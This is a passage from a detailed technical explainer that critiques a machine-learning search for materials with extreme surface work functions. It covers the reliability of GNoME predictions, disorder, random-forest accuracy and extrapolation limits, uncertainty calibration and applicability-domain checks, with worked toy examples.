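The GNoME paper had already named disorder and the difficulty of synthesis as open problems. There is also some good evidence for its predictions. Researchers had made the 736 matching crystals without using GNoME's predictions, so the method does arrive at real compounds. GNoME also contained 2,202 of the 3,182 compositions that another large database, the Materials Project, had added since the work began, and the structures agreed for 91% of them. When the team recalculated two- and three-element crystals with a more accurate approximation than PBE, 84% remained stable. In a talk that October,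 Aykol (2024), a co-author of the paper, said that chemists had used GNoME's stability data to help make new four-element chlorides.

The success rate for the rest of the list is unknown, because nobody has tried to make most of it. Despite their criticisms, Cheetham and Seshadri found the overall compositions credible and thought the approach sound, though they wanted its users to build in more chemical knowledge.

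### What later work found

Later studies have mostly supported the point about disorder. Cavignac and colleagues applied a model that estimates whether a compound will be disordered from its chemical formula alone. It flagged 80–84% of GNoME's compounds and 37–43% of Alexandria's stable ones, compared with 35% of those in the experimental ICSD. Compounds with more elements are more prone to disorder, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, because the model still flagged 59–65% of three-element compounds in GNoME and 35–39% in Alexandria. Cavignac and colleagues run Alexandria, so they have an interest in this comparison, but another group built the model.

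GNoME's compounds are also unusually rich in metals. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) used machine learning to select the GNoME structures that chemists could probably make. Of the four-element compounds it selected, 81% contained three or more metals, compared with 23% of the four-element compounds that people have made. A search for metallic compounds will keep many of these. Similar metals are also the elements most likely to mix.

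*Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) partly supports both sides on novelty. It compared 5,000 public GNoME entries with the formulas added to the ICSD since 1980. Only 3.6% had a combination of elements found in those formulas, but 76.8% had a familiar ratio of atoms, such as 1:1:1. The 5,000 entries were not a random sample, so the figures may not hold for the full list.

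The best evidence on whether such compounds form comes from the laboratory, but it has been disputed. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts. Other chemists re-examined its X-ray data and concluded that none were new, mostly because the samples were probably known disordered compounds. The A-Lab team later corrected its count to 36 of 57 and explained that the targets had been new to its platform and that partly disordered products counted as successes.

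Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, used a stricter standard. They tried to make 34 three-element compounds that Alexandria or two similar databases listed as stable or nearly so, by melting the elements together in an electric arc. Eight formed the predicted structure or a close alternative with the same composition. Three of the eight were already in the literature, and three were entirely new: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. Another ten appeared to form a disordered version of the predicted structure, although for three of these the team could not distinguish order from disorder using X-rays. Most of the others separated into several compounds or gave X-ray patterns that the team could not identify.

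Of these compounds, 31 appeared in more than one database, and 14 of those were stable in one and unstable in another. For two of them, the databases differed by about 100 meV per atom, twice the tolerance in the work function search.

The successes followed a pattern, though. The disorder model gave 14 of the targets a probability above 50%, and none of those formed as predicted. Eleven targets had a disorder probability below 20%, were stable according to one database, OQMD, and had no vibration that would pull the crystal apart. Eight of these eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. Di Gianluca and colleagues worked out these criteria from the same 34 results, so the criteria still need to be tested on new compounds. But they fit an earlier study in which another group made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all from one well-understood chemical family. The purest products in that study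 were at least 130 meV per atom more stable than any competing mixture.

The 34 targets are a fair comparison for the work function search because most are metallic compounds from the same kind of database, although they did not come from GNoME and arc melting is only one way to make a compound. If anything, the search had looser criteria. All eight compounds that formed were at least 10 meV per atom more stable than the competing mixtures in OQMD, whereas Meng and colleagues accepted compounds up to 50 meV per atom less stable and did not filter for disorder.

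A disordered compound may still have a work function close to the calculated one. La₆NdS₈, for example, has one of the lowest values in the study, and its lanthanum and neodymium would probably mix. The two metals are chemically so alike that the mixed surface might well have a similar work function. The compound would be less of a discovery, though, and several entries on the list could turn out to be versions of one material. If the elements were less alike, the top layer of a disordered crystal would vary from place to place, and the calculated value might not describe it at all.

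Disorder also affects the count of 10.7 million surfaces. In the ordered version of TbSmSeO₂, a cut that exposes terbium and one that exposes samarium count as two surfaces, but in the mixed crystal they would be the same surface. It is unknown how many of GNoME's 6.5 million surfaces are duplicates of this kind. The disorder model needs only a chemical formula, so anyone could run it on the study's final candidates without new DFT calculations.

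## How does the model predict a surface's work function?

Running DFT on all 10.7 million surfaces would have taken too long. Schindler and colleagues used about 440,000 core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour) to calculate the 58,332 work functions in the training data, or about 7.5 core-hours each. At that rate, DFT for the new search would have needed about 80 million core-hours, or eleven months on 10,000 cores. The random forest is about 100,000 times faster than DFT, but its predictions differ from the DFT values by about 0.1 eV on average.

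### The training data

The 58,332 work functions come from 33,631 slabs, which Schindler and colleagues cut from 3,716 crystals. There are more work functions than slabs because the two sides of a slab often have different terminations, and a single DFT calculation gives a value for each side.

The crystals came from the Materials Project. The team kept metallic compounds that people had already made, with at most three elements, at most ten atoms in the repeating unit and an energy less than 20 meV per atom above the convex hull. An earlier version of the data also included semiconductors and insulators, but the team dropped them because PBE band gaps are unreliable. The work functions range from 1.17 to 11.07 eV and roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 3.92 eV and a standard deviation of 0.86 eV.

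All of these surfaces are unrelaxed, so the atoms are where they were inside the crystal. When Schindler and colleagues relaxed the most extreme surfaces, the low work functions rose by 0.20 eV on average and the high ones fell by 0.62 eV. They think the longer tail at the high end is partly an artefact of cuts that left a small atom, such as oxygen or hydrogen, unrealistically far above the next layer. A model trained on these data reproduces such artefacts, which is one reason Meng and colleagues relaxed the best candidates afterwards.

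The training crystals also contain fewer elements than many of those in the search. None has the four or five elements typical of GNoME's compounds, so tests on these data can't show how well the model handles them. The difference may not matter much. In the training data, compounds with two and three elements have nearly the same average work function (4.00 and 3.89 eV), and Schindler and colleagues suggest that this is because the work function depends mainly on which atoms are in the top layer. According to Meng and colleagues, the two sets also cover the same elements.

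### Fifteen numbers for each surface

The random forest's 15 descriptors cover only the top three layers of a slab. A layer is a group of atoms within 0.4 ångströms of the same height.

Most of the descriptors come from four properties of the elements. Electronegativity measures how strongly an atom attracts electrons in a bond. The first ionization energy is the energy needed to remove one electron from a free atom. The third property is the inverse of the atomic radius, and the fourth is the Mendeleev number, an element's place in a list that puts chemically similar elements side by side. A layer can contain several elements, so Schindler and colleagues calculated the lowest, highest and average value of each property in each layer. This gave 36 descriptors, and the researchers used seven more to describe the geometry. They then repeatedly removed the least useful descriptor and retrained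 the model, until 15 were left.

| Part of the surface | Descriptors |
|---|---|
| Top layer | average and lowest electronegativity; average and lowest inverse radius; average ionization energy; average Mendeleev number |
| Second layer | highest electronegativity; average and lowest ionization energy; lowest Mendeleev number |
| Third layer | average ionization energy |
| Geometry | atoms per unit area in the top layer; distances from the top layer to the second and third; smallest angle between the vertical and a line from a top atom to a neighbour |

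The model can make a decent estimate from so few numbers because the work function depends on how tightly the material holds its electrons and on the surface dipole, and electronegativity and ionization energy are related to both. The mobile electrons of a metal screen the charges of deeper atoms, so a description of the top three layers includes most of what affects the work function.

The order of the layers also matters. In the training data, the average work function is low for surfaces with alkali or alkaline-earth metals on top and sulfur or selenium underneath, and high when the order is reversed. A model given only the chemical formula could not distinguish these surfaces.

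Schindler and colleagues tested how much the descriptors contributed. Guessing the average work function for every surface gives a mean absolute error of 0.60 eV. Automatminer, a general-purpose program that used 200 descriptors, did only slightly better when given the whole crystal. It improved when given the top five atomic layers, but its error was still at least four times the random forest's. Even a linear formula with the 15 surface descriptors beat Automatminer. The team concluded that the choice of descriptors mattered far more than the choice of model.

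However, two surfaces with different arrangements of atoms can have the same values for all 15 descriptors, and the random forest will then predict the same work function for both.

### How a random forest works

A decision tree sorts surfaces into groups using cut-offs on their descriptors, and it predicts the same value for every surface in a group. A random forest averages many such trees. A toy version needs only one descriptor, the lowest electronegativity in the top layer, and six invented surfaces:

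| Surface | Lowest electronegativity | Work function (eV) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| B | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| C | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| D | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| E | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| F | 2.5 | 5.6 |

To build the first tree, the program draws six surfaces at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. Suppose it draws A, A, B, D, E and F. It tries every possible cut-off and keeps the one that leaves the work functions closest to their group's average. The best cut-off is 1.3, which separates A, A and B from D, E and F. A second cut-off at 2.25 separates F from D and E. For each group, the tree predicts the average work function of the training surfaces in it.

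Two more trees, built from other random draws, have different cut-offs and predictions:

| Tree | Surfaces drawn | Predicted work function (eV) by lowest electronegativity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A, B, D, E, F | below 1.3: 2.33; from 1.3 to 2.25: 4.30; above 2.25: 5.60 |
| 2 | B, C, C, D, E, E | below 1.15: 2.60; from 1.15 to 1.45: 3.40; above 1.45: 4.40 |
| 3 | A, C, D, D, F, F | below 1.1: 2.20; from 1.1 to 2.05: 3.80; above 2.05: 5.60 |

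For a new surface with a lowest electronegativity of 1.5, the trees predict 4.30, 4.40 and 3.80 eV. The forest's prediction is the average, 4.17 eV. A single tree's prediction depends heavily on which surfaces were in its draw, and averaging over many trees reduces this dependence.

The real forest works the same way, but at each step the program can choose any of the 15 descriptors as well as the cut-off, and the trees have far more groups. The spread of the trees' predictions also gives a first estimate of the uncertainty, which Meng and colleagues then corrected.

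### How large are the errors?

Meng and colleagues used their own software to retrain the model of Schindler and colleagues, then tested it in four ways. The errors below are mean absolute errors relative to DFT.

| Test | Error (eV) |
|---|---|
| Same surfaces used for training and testing | 0.032 |
| Random five-fold cross-validation | 0.104 |
| Five-fold cross-validation with whole materials held out | 0.12 |
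| Training on 2 to 10 eV, testing outside that range | 1.87 |

The 0.032 eV figure is a poor measure of the model's accuracy on new compounds. Each tree's random draw includes about 63% of the training surfaces on average, so most of the trees were trained on the correct answer for any surface in the test.

In five-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the data into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat this until each part has served as the test. If they divide the surfaces at random, the test is still too easy. Each crystal in the data has about 15 surfaces, some of them almost identical, so the training data usually contain surfaces closely related to the test surfaces. Witman and Schindler (2024), in *MatFold*, used the same data and the same kind of forest and found that a model's expected error can change by a factor of two to three depending on how one divides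 the data.

The 0.12 eV figure is the most relevant to the search because almost all of the compounds in GNoME and Alexandria are missing from the training data. In this test, the team kept all surfaces of a material on the same side of the data split, so the model had to predict work functions for materials it had not been trained on. Hsu, Schlesinger and colleagues (2025), in *FIRE-GNN*, got almost the same result, 0.124 eV, when they ran the original forest on a similar split.

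The model's error in the search may be larger than this figure. When Hsu and colleagues held out five space groups, which are types of crystal symmetry, the forest's error rose to 0.288 eV. Many GNoME compounds have symmetries that are rare among known crystals, so the error for some of them may be closer to this value. The average error is also measured mostly on surfaces with ordinary work functions, between about 3 and 5 eV, while the search was for extreme ones. The errors are relative to PBE calculations, so any bias in PBE carries over to the model's predictions.

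### Why the model fails beyond its training range

The model's main weakness is predicting work functions outside the range it was trained on. In the fourth test, Meng and colleagues trained it only on surfaces with work functions between 2 and 10 eV and tested it on those below 2 or above 10 eV. The average error was 1.87 eV, and R² was negative, which means the model did worse than always guessing the test set's average.

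The toy trees show why. Suppose a new surface has a lowest electronegativity of 0.8, about that of rubidium or caesium, and a true work function of 1.5 eV. The three trees put it in their lowest groups and predict 2.33, 2.60 and 2.20 eV, which average 2.38 eV. A lower electronegativity would not change the prediction, because the surface would stay in the same groups. For a surface with an electronegativity of 3.0, the trees predict 5.20 eV, less than the 5.6 eV of surface F.

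An average can never be lower than the lowest number in it or higher than the highest. The predictions usually don't reach even those limits, because most groups mix extreme surfaces with less extreme ones. Even for surface A, which is in the training data with a work function of 2.2 eV, the model predicts 2.38 eV. Random forests have this problem in any field. *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019) used a random forest to predict the radii of planets. When the paper varied the forest's inputs beyond the training range, the predicted radius stayed at the upper or lower bound from the training data.

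The hard limits explain only part of the 1.87 eV average error. The lowest surface in the data is 0.83 eV below the training range used in this test, and the highest is 1.07 eV above it. If the model had always predicted the nearest limit, its average error would have been at most 1.07 eV. It must have predicted values well inside the range for many of the extreme surfaces.

The search used a model trained on all the data, with work functions from 1.17 to 11.07 eV, so the targets of 2.0 and 6.0 eV are within its range. But the model had few examples near the ends of that range. Schindler and colleagues found only 340 slabs, about 1% of the total, that had a work function below 2 or above 7 eV and did not take too much energy to cleave.

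The forest is therefore best at finding new surfaces that resemble known extreme ones, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. It could easily miss a surface whose work function is extreme for an unfamiliar reason. The team reduced this risk by using looser cut-offs at this stage than for the final list. But they ran DFT only on surfaces with extreme predictions, so the number of misses is unknown. The lowest work function they found, 1.28 eV, is close to the 1.25 eV that Schindler and colleagues had already reported for another compound.

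Switching to a neural network would not necessarily solve this. *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) trained models on compounds with moderate formation energies and tested them on compounds with extreme ones. Predictions from CGCNN, a widely used graph network, clustered near the training range. A method that first learned a general description of materials and then fitted the property separately predicted values well outside that range.

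In *Known Unknowns*, Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025) used a different kind of model, which starts from a known material and predicts how the property changes with the difference between that material and the new one. If a similar difference raised the property elsewhere in the training data, the model can predict a value above the highest one it was trained on. They held out the 5% of materials with the highest values in each of 12 datasets. For stiffness under compression, 60% of the model's top picks were among the true top materials, compared with at most 22% for three other methods. This measure gave extra weight to ordinary materials ranked too high. For some other properties, the model did little or no better than the other methods. They did not test work functions, but their method is meant for finding extreme values.

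### Which descriptors matter most?

Meng and colleagues used SHAP, a method based on game theory, to measure how much each descriptor contributes to the predictions. For each surface, SHAP takes the difference between the model's prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the descriptors.

Suppose the model used just two descriptors, electronegativity and packing, and predicted 2.3 eV for a surface, compared with an average prediction of 3.9 eV. If electronegativity is added first, it lowers the prediction by 1.1 eV, and packing then lowers it by another 0.5 eV. If packing is added first, it lowers the prediction by 0.3 eV, and electronegativity then lowers it by 1.3 eV. SHAP averages over the two orders, so electronegativity gets −1.2 eV and packing gets −0.4 eV, which add up to the full difference of −1.6 eV. A descriptor's overall importance is the average absolute value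 of its contributions across all surfaces.

The lowest electronegativity in the top layer accounts for 26% of the total feature importance. Together with the average Mendeleev number and average ionization energy of the same layer, it accounts for 44%. The predicted work function rises with the lowest electronegativity. This makes physical sense because atoms with low electronegativity tend to give up electrons to their neighbours, which leaves the positive side of the surface dipole facing the vacuum.

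It also makes sense that the lowest value is more useful than the average. If a top layer contains both lanthanum and sulfur, the average hides the strongly electron-donating lanthanum. Schindler and colleagues cite an analysis of about 30 two-element compounds, which found that the work function followed the electronegativity of the less electronegative element more closely than any average of the two.

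The percentages are only a rough guide. Electronegativity, ionization energy, atomic radius and Mendeleev number are closely related, so a different set of descriptors could give different percentages. SHAP also describes how this model makes its predictions, which may differ from what determines the work function in a real material.

The paper is unclear about how geometry affects the predictions. Meng and colleagues report that larger distances between layers go with a higher predicted work function, but conclude in the same sentence that smaller distances raise it. They also define the packing descriptor as the number of atoms per unit area, but take high values to mean loose packing. If high values mean dense packing, as the definition implies, the trend would match the one in elemental metals, where densely packed facets tend to have higher work functions.

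The top atoms alone are not enough to predict the work function. In the training data, only about 15% of surfaces with an alkali or alkaline-earth metal in the top layer have a work function below 2.5 eV, and about 7% have one above 5.5 eV. The less important descriptors help the model tell these cases apart.

### A more accurate graph network

FIRE-GNN, which Hsu and colleagues trained on the same data, has a mean absolute error of 0.065 eV when whole crystals are held out, about half that of the random forest. Peter Schindler worked on both models.

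In each round, a graph network updates every atom's list of numbers using the lists of the atoms linked to it, so information spreads through the slab. The network then combines all the lists into a prediction. It can capture details that 15 descriptors miss, but it is not necessarily more accurate. In the 2024 talk *Surface Property Predictions*, Schindler reported an error of 0.35 eV for ALIGNN, an earlier graph network, which is much larger than the random forest's error.

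Most networks for crystals treat all directions alike. This works for the interior, whose properties stay the same when the crystal is turned over, but turning a slab over swaps the work functions of its top and bottom surfaces. Hsu and colleagues therefore gave the network each atom's height in the slab. In one existing network, iComformer, this reduced the error for the top surface from 0.204 to 0.122 eV.

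They also added the forces on the atoms, calculated with Orb-v3, a learned interatomic potential. Inside a stable crystal, the forces on each atom nearly cancel. Cutting the crystal removes some of the surface atoms' neighbours, so the remaining forces probably help the network identify which atoms are at the surface and how strongly the cut has disturbed them. In the network that became FIRE-GNN, adding the heights alone reduced the error from 0.259 to 0.252 eV, and adding the forces as well reduced it to 0.065 eV.

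Hsu and colleagues then compared the two models on harder tests:

| Held out of training | Always guessing the average (eV) | Random forest (eV) | FIRE-GNN (eV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole crystals | 0.667 | 0.124 | 0.065 |
| Five elements | 0.531 | 0.134 | 0.114 |
| Five space groups | 0.647 | 0.288 | 0.204 |
| Two groups of the periodic table | 0.796 | 0.302 | 0.310 |

The last row matters most for extreme work functions because the two groups left out of the training data are the alkaline-earth metals, which often produce very low work functions, and the halogens, which often produce very high ones. FIRE-GNN is no better than the forest in this test. The team did not test either model on work functions outside the training range, so it is unclear whether FIRE-GNN would outperform the forest there.

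FIRE-GNN is also less accurate for certain slabs. Its average error is 0.371 eV for slabs containing fluorine and 0.152 eV for those containing oxygen. For slabs thicker than 30 ångströms, the error is more than six times as large, probably because information cannot travel from one side of the slab to the other in the model's few rounds of calculation.

Several newer models from 2026 cover other materials. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Work Function via Implicit Reasoning on Electrostatic Potential Landscapes*, trained a model to match each crystal structure with the curve of its electrostatic potential. The model reads the vacuum level from the curve, predicts the Fermi level separately and subtracts it from the vacuum level, as in a DFT calculation. Its average error on 1,896 two-dimensional materials (crystals only a few atoms thick) was 0.265 eV. This was lower than the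 error of a random forest and several graph networks, but it can't be compared directly with FIRE-GNN's 0.065 eV. *Interpretation of Crystal Energy Landscapes with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) used 3,520 two-dimensional materials and a type of neural network designed to be easier to interpret. Enlarging the network eventually worsened its work function predictions.

*Work Function and High-Coverage Adsorption Energy as Hydrogen-Evolution Descriptors on Ag-Au-Pd-Pt Alloys* (2026) uses a graph network that takes an unrelaxed surface as input but is trained on values from relaxed surfaces, so it learns to include the effect of relaxation. This approach could be useful for a search like this one, but the network covers only alloys of silver, gold, palladium and platinum. Extending it to all metals would require relaxing tens of thousands of training surfaces with DFT.

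Meng and colleagues mention FIRE-GNN's lower error but do not explain why they kept the random forest. The forest has some practical advantages. It uses only the top three layers, so it can handle thick slabs, and it does not need forces, which FIRE-GNN would have required for about 11 million surfaces. Its lower accuracy is also acceptable if DFT checks the final candidates, although a more accurate model would waste fewer DFT calculations and probably miss fewer good surfaces. Because the forest's input is only 15 numbers per surface, it is also fairly easy to measure how much a new surface differs from the training data. Meng and colleagues used this difference to decide which predictions to discard.

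## How did the authors decide which predictions to trust?

Meng and colleagues added two safeguards to the earlier forest. One is an error bar for each prediction, rescaled to match the size of the errors the model makes on test data. The other is a score for how much a surface differs from the training data. The team discarded every surface with too high a score, which removed at most about 5% of the surfaces. It used the error bars later, when it compared the model's predictions with DFT, but not in the selection the paper describes. Ryan Jacobs had helped develop both methods at Wisconsin before this study.

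### Turning disagreement into an error bar

The standard deviation of the trees' predictions is a raw estimate of the uncertainty. In the toy forest of the previous section, the three trees predicted 4.30, 4.40 and 3.80 eV for a new surface, so the raw uncertainty is 0.26 eV. If all three had predicted about 4.2 eV, the uncertainty would have been close to zero.

This spread may not match the size of the real error. In *Calibrated bootstrap for uncertainty quantification in regression models*, Palmer, Du and colleagues (2021) found that the spread usually rises with the error but is on the wrong scale. In their three main tests of random forests, it was too wide. This is probably because the spread measures how much the individual trees' predictions vary, while the forest averages those predictions, which cancels some of the trees' errors.

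They correct the scale with a straight line:

σ_cal = a σ_raw + b.

The same a and b apply to every prediction. To find them, one trains the model on part of the data, predicts the rest, and records each error R together with the raw spread. One then assumes that every error comes from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ_cal, and chooses the a and b that make the observed errors most likely. This is the same as minimising the sum, over all the held-out predictions, of

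ln(σ_cal²) + R²/σ_cal².

The first term grows as the error bar widens, and the second grows as it narrows. For an error of 0.2 eV, the two terms sum to −0.6 with a bar of 0.1 eV, −2.2 with a bar of 0.2 eV and −1.6 with a bar of 0.4 eV, so the sum is lowest when the bar matches the error. For a group of predictions with the same raw spread, the best bar is their root-mean-square (RMS) error, the square root of the average squared error.

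Suppose held-out predictions with a raw spread of 0.10 eV have an RMS error of 0.09 eV, and those with a spread of 0.40 eV have an error of 0.27 eV. The line through these points has a = 0.6 and b = 0.03 eV, so the toy forest's raw uncertainty of 0.26 eV becomes 0.19 eV. These numbers are invented but realistic. Palmer and colleagues obtained a = 0.65 and b = 0.03, with b in units of the data's standard deviation, for a forest that predicted how easily impurity atoms move through metals.

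### What calibration changed

To check error bars, one divides each error by its bar. The result is the z-score:

z = (Φ_ML − Φ_DFT)/σ,

where Φ_ML is the forest's prediction and Φ_DFT the DFT value. If the bars are right, the z-scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Meng and colleagues report these results on held-out data:

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration | Ideal |
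|---|---|---|---|
| Mean z-score | −0.001 | 0.021 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of z-scores | 0.676 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Average miscalibration area | about 0.08 | 0.053 | 0 |
| Slope of error against error bar | 0.73 | 1.09 | 1 |

A standard deviation of 0.676 means the errors were typically about two-thirds as large as the raw bars. For example, a raw bar of 0.30 eV went with a typical error of about 0.20 eV. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 86% of them would fall within one raw bar, compared with about 68% for correctly sized bars. The raw bars therefore made the model look less reliable than it was.

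The jump to 0.999 is less impressive than it looks because choosing a and b by maximum likelihood makes the average squared z-score exactly 1 on the data used for the fit. A value of 0.999 on other data mainly shows that the correction carries over to similar surfaces.

The slope of RMS error against error-bar size is a harder test. To measure it, Meng and colleagues sorted the predictions by error-bar size into 174 groups of about 1,000 and compared each group's RMS error with its average error bar. Before calibration, the error rose by only 0.073 eV for each 0.10 eV increase in the error bar. After calibration, it rose by 0.109 eV, so the widest bars may now be slightly too narrow.

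The miscalibration area measures the shape of the distribution as well as its width. It is the area between two curves, one showing the share of predictions below each z-score and the other showing the share expected from the ideal bell curve. A model with many tiny errors and a few huge ones could have a standard deviation of 1 and still have a large miscalibration area. The area fell by about a third, so the error bars improved, but the z-scores still don't quite follow the ideal curve.

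Such results are normal for random forests. In *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024), Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues applied the same method to forests for 33 properties, from the strength of concrete to the conductivity of lithium compounds. Calibration raised the average slope from 0.76 to 0.94 and made the error bars match the errors more closely for 30 of the 33 properties.

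It is unclear how Meng and colleagues chose the held-out data for this test. If they split the surfaces at random, the error bars could be about 15% too narrow for new compounds, because the random forest's average error was that much larger when whole materials were held out.

### When the trees agree and are wrong

Calibration changes the size of the error bars, but they still measure only how much the trees' predictions differ. Those predictions can all be wrong in the same way, as they are in the toy forest for the surface at 1.5 eV, which is lower than any tree can predict. Their spread is 0.17 eV, which the invented calibration reduces to 0.13 eV, but the actual error is 0.88 eV, almost seven times the calibrated error bar.

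Palmer and colleagues warn that the spread among trees measures how much a prediction depends on the random draw of training data, but misses any bias that all the trees share. They expect calibrated error bars to underestimate the error, perhaps severely, for data unlike the training set. This risk is especially high for surfaces with extreme work functions.

For surfaces on which the model is reliable, the error bars could have helped the search. One of the cut-offs used to select surfaces for DFT was a predicted work function of 2.2 eV. A surface predicted at 2.10 ± 0.05 eV passes with only about a 2% chance of being below 2.0 eV, while one predicted at 2.3 ± 0.3 eV fails despite a chance of about 16%. Ranking surfaces by this probability would have used the calibration and might have found more surfaces with the same number of DFT calculations.

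### Measuring distance from the training data

The domain check is meant to catch surfaces for which neither the prediction nor its error bar is reliable. It comes from *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024). A surface is in-domain if its descriptors are similar enough to those of the training surfaces, and out-of-domain otherwise.

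Schultz and colleagues use kernel density estimation to measure how densely the training data fill the area around a new point. Checking only whether each descriptor lies within the range of the training data would miss empty regions inside that range, like the middle of a ring of points. To estimate the density, they first rescale the descriptors so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then place a small bump on every training point. Each bump is highest at its centre and falls to zero at a fixed distance. The density at any location is the sum of the bumps' heights there.

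The dissimilarity score compares the density at a new surface x with the highest density at any training surface:

d = 1 − density(x)/highest density.

The score runs from 0, for a surface that lies where the training data are densest, to 1, for a surface with no training surface close enough to contribute.

The six toy surfaces had lowest electronegativities of 0.9, 1.0, 1.3, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.5. Each has a bump one unit high that reaches 0.5 to either side. Of the six, the surface at 1.3 has the highest density, where the bumps add up to 2.64. A new surface at 1.5 gets 0.84 from the bump at 1.3 and 0.96 from the bump at 1.6, or 1.80 in total, so its score is 1 − 1.80/2.64 = 0.32. A surface at 3.0 gets nothing from any bump, so it scores 1.

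The surface that the toy forest mispredicted by 0.88 eV has an electronegativity of 0.8. Its score is also 0.32, because two training surfaces are close by, so it would easily pass the check. A surface can have descriptors similar to those of the training surfaces and still have a work function more extreme than any the forest can predict.

Meng and colleagues describe d as a negative log-likelihood, which could fall outside the range 0 to 1. But their cut-off of 0.97 fits the formula above, which comes from the paper they cite. With that formula, a surface passes if the density around it is at least 3% of the maximum.

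### Choosing the cut-off

The method sets the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar data by how much error people will tolerate, because there is no natural boundary. Schultz and colleagues first have the model predict unfamiliar data with known answers. Besides splitting the data at random, they group similar points into two or three clusters, train the model without one cluster and test it on that cluster. They then sort all the predictions by d into ten groups and calculate each group's RMS error. By default, a group counts as unreliable if its error is at least the standard deviation of the data, which means the model does no better than guessing the average.

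Meng and colleagues chose a stricter limit of about half the standard deviation, which their predictions reached at d = 0.97. Hsu and colleagues give the standard deviation of this dataset as 0.86 eV, so the limit is an RMS error of about 0.43 eV. This is the error near the d = 0.97 cutoff, and most accepted predictions should be much more accurate. In random cross-validation, the forest's RMS error works out to about 0.19 eV.

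The authors cite Jacobs and colleagues for the view that ratios below about 0.5 are very good, but the best category in that paper ends at 0.4, and 0.4 to 0.7 is "modest". An error of 0.43 eV is also large compared with the differences that matter in this search. It could account for the whole difference between a surface at 2.0 eV and one above 2.4 eV.

The team then checked how well the cut-off separated reliable predictions from unreliable ones:

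| | Passed as in-domain | Flagged as out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 84% | about 6% |
| Unreliable | 0.64% | 9.4% |

The paper gives the share of correct classifications as 95.4%, but 84% and 9.4% add up to 93.4%. The 6% in the table is what remains after the three reported figures. The 0.64% is a share of all predictions, only about 10% of which were unreliable, so roughly one in sixteen unreliable predictions was accepted as reliable.

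In this method, a prediction called "reliable" can still have a large error, because the term describes the average error of a group of predictions with similar scores. The groups also depend on d, the score being tested, and Schultz and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the results.

They also ran a test without groups, classing each prediction as reliable or unreliable by its own error. For random forests, the score cut-off that best balanced the two kinds of mistake accepted essentially every prediction on three of the five datasets. Predictions with higher scores still tended to have larger errors, but the near-perfect separation they found for groups did not hold for individual predictions.

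### How strict was the check?

Meng and colleagues report that about 10.5 million of roughly 11 million surfaces, or up to 95%, passed the check, and they take this as a sign that the model applies broadly. The share would be 98% of the 10.7 million surfaces in their more detailed count, and by either count the check did little to narrow the search.

Part of the reason is that the new compounds contain the same 80 or so elements as the training data. Eleven of the 15 descriptors are averages, minimums or maximums of elemental properties, so their values for the new surfaces cannot fall outside the range set by the elements. Only unusual combinations of these values can stand out. The more elements a layer contains, the closer its averages usually are to the middle of the range, where the training data are likely to be dense. The check may therefore rate a five-element GNoME compound as similar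 to the training data, even though those data contain no compound with more than three elements.

Schultz and colleagues set the width of the bumps with a routine from scikit-learn, a common machine-learning library. By default, the routine makes a bump wide enough to reach the nearest 30% of the training data, on average. Bumps this wide blur small gaps in the data, so the check mostly detects surfaces far from everything in the training set.

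An error limit of 0.43 eV can allow predictions for surfaces with elements missing from the forest's training data. When Hsu and colleagues trained the forest without alkaline-earth metals or halogens, its RMS error on surfaces containing them was about 0.38 eV, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. Its error for unfamiliar crystal symmetries was slightly smaller. None of the 15 descriptors records crystal symmetry, so the domain check can detect an unusual symmetry only through its effect on the arrangement of the surface atoms.

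One of the chemical tests by Schultz and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They used data on impurities in metals to test whether the score could identify groups of elements that chemists would consider foreign to the training set. Most noble gases and actinides scored as foreign, but the lanthanides scored closer to the training data than expected, although no lanthanide had served as a host metal. At the best-balanced cut-off, 36% of the materials that passed belonged to foreign groups. The score worked much better for steels, where it separated iron alloys from copper and aluminium alloys almost perfectly.

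But the method can reject many candidates. Jacobs and colleagues applied it to about 19 million perovskite oxides while looking for fuel-cell catalysts. When they checked the stability predictions, only 50.9% passed, even with the looser default limit. Later in the same search, a model trained on 137 measurements of thermal expansion had only 177 of 12,530 candidates in its domain. The forest for work functions was trained on 58,332 values covering nearly all the relevant elements, which probably explains some of its high pass rate. Its small number of descriptors also helps, because density estimates become less reliable with many dimensions. Schultz and colleagues recommend using no more than about 50.

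A pass therefore means that the training data includes surfaces with similar top layers. It is weaker evidence that the prediction for a particular four- or five-element compound is accurate.

### The missing surfaces above 7 eV

When Meng and colleagues applied the check to the training data, most surfaces passed, but it classed every surface with a work function above 7 eV as out-of-domain. The training values go up to 11.07 eV, so the check excludes roughly the upper third of the range. New surfaces that resemble those examples would also fail the check and would not be tested with DFT.

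The check does not use the work function, so these surfaces must have unusual descriptors. They probably have top layers rich in small, strongly electron-attracting atoms such as fluorine or oxygen, which are rare in a dataset of metals. Work functions this high are also rare, at 3.6 standard deviations above the average.

Excluding the out-of-domain surfaces at the high end may have done more good than harm, since some of the highest values may come from the unrealistic cuts that Schindler and colleagues suspected. But the check cannot distinguish those artefacts from surfaces that really have a work function of 8 eV. The search therefore gives almost no information about how high the work function of a metallic compound can go. The low end had no such gap, as only a small fraction of surfaces there were out of domain.

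### Another way to use uncertainty

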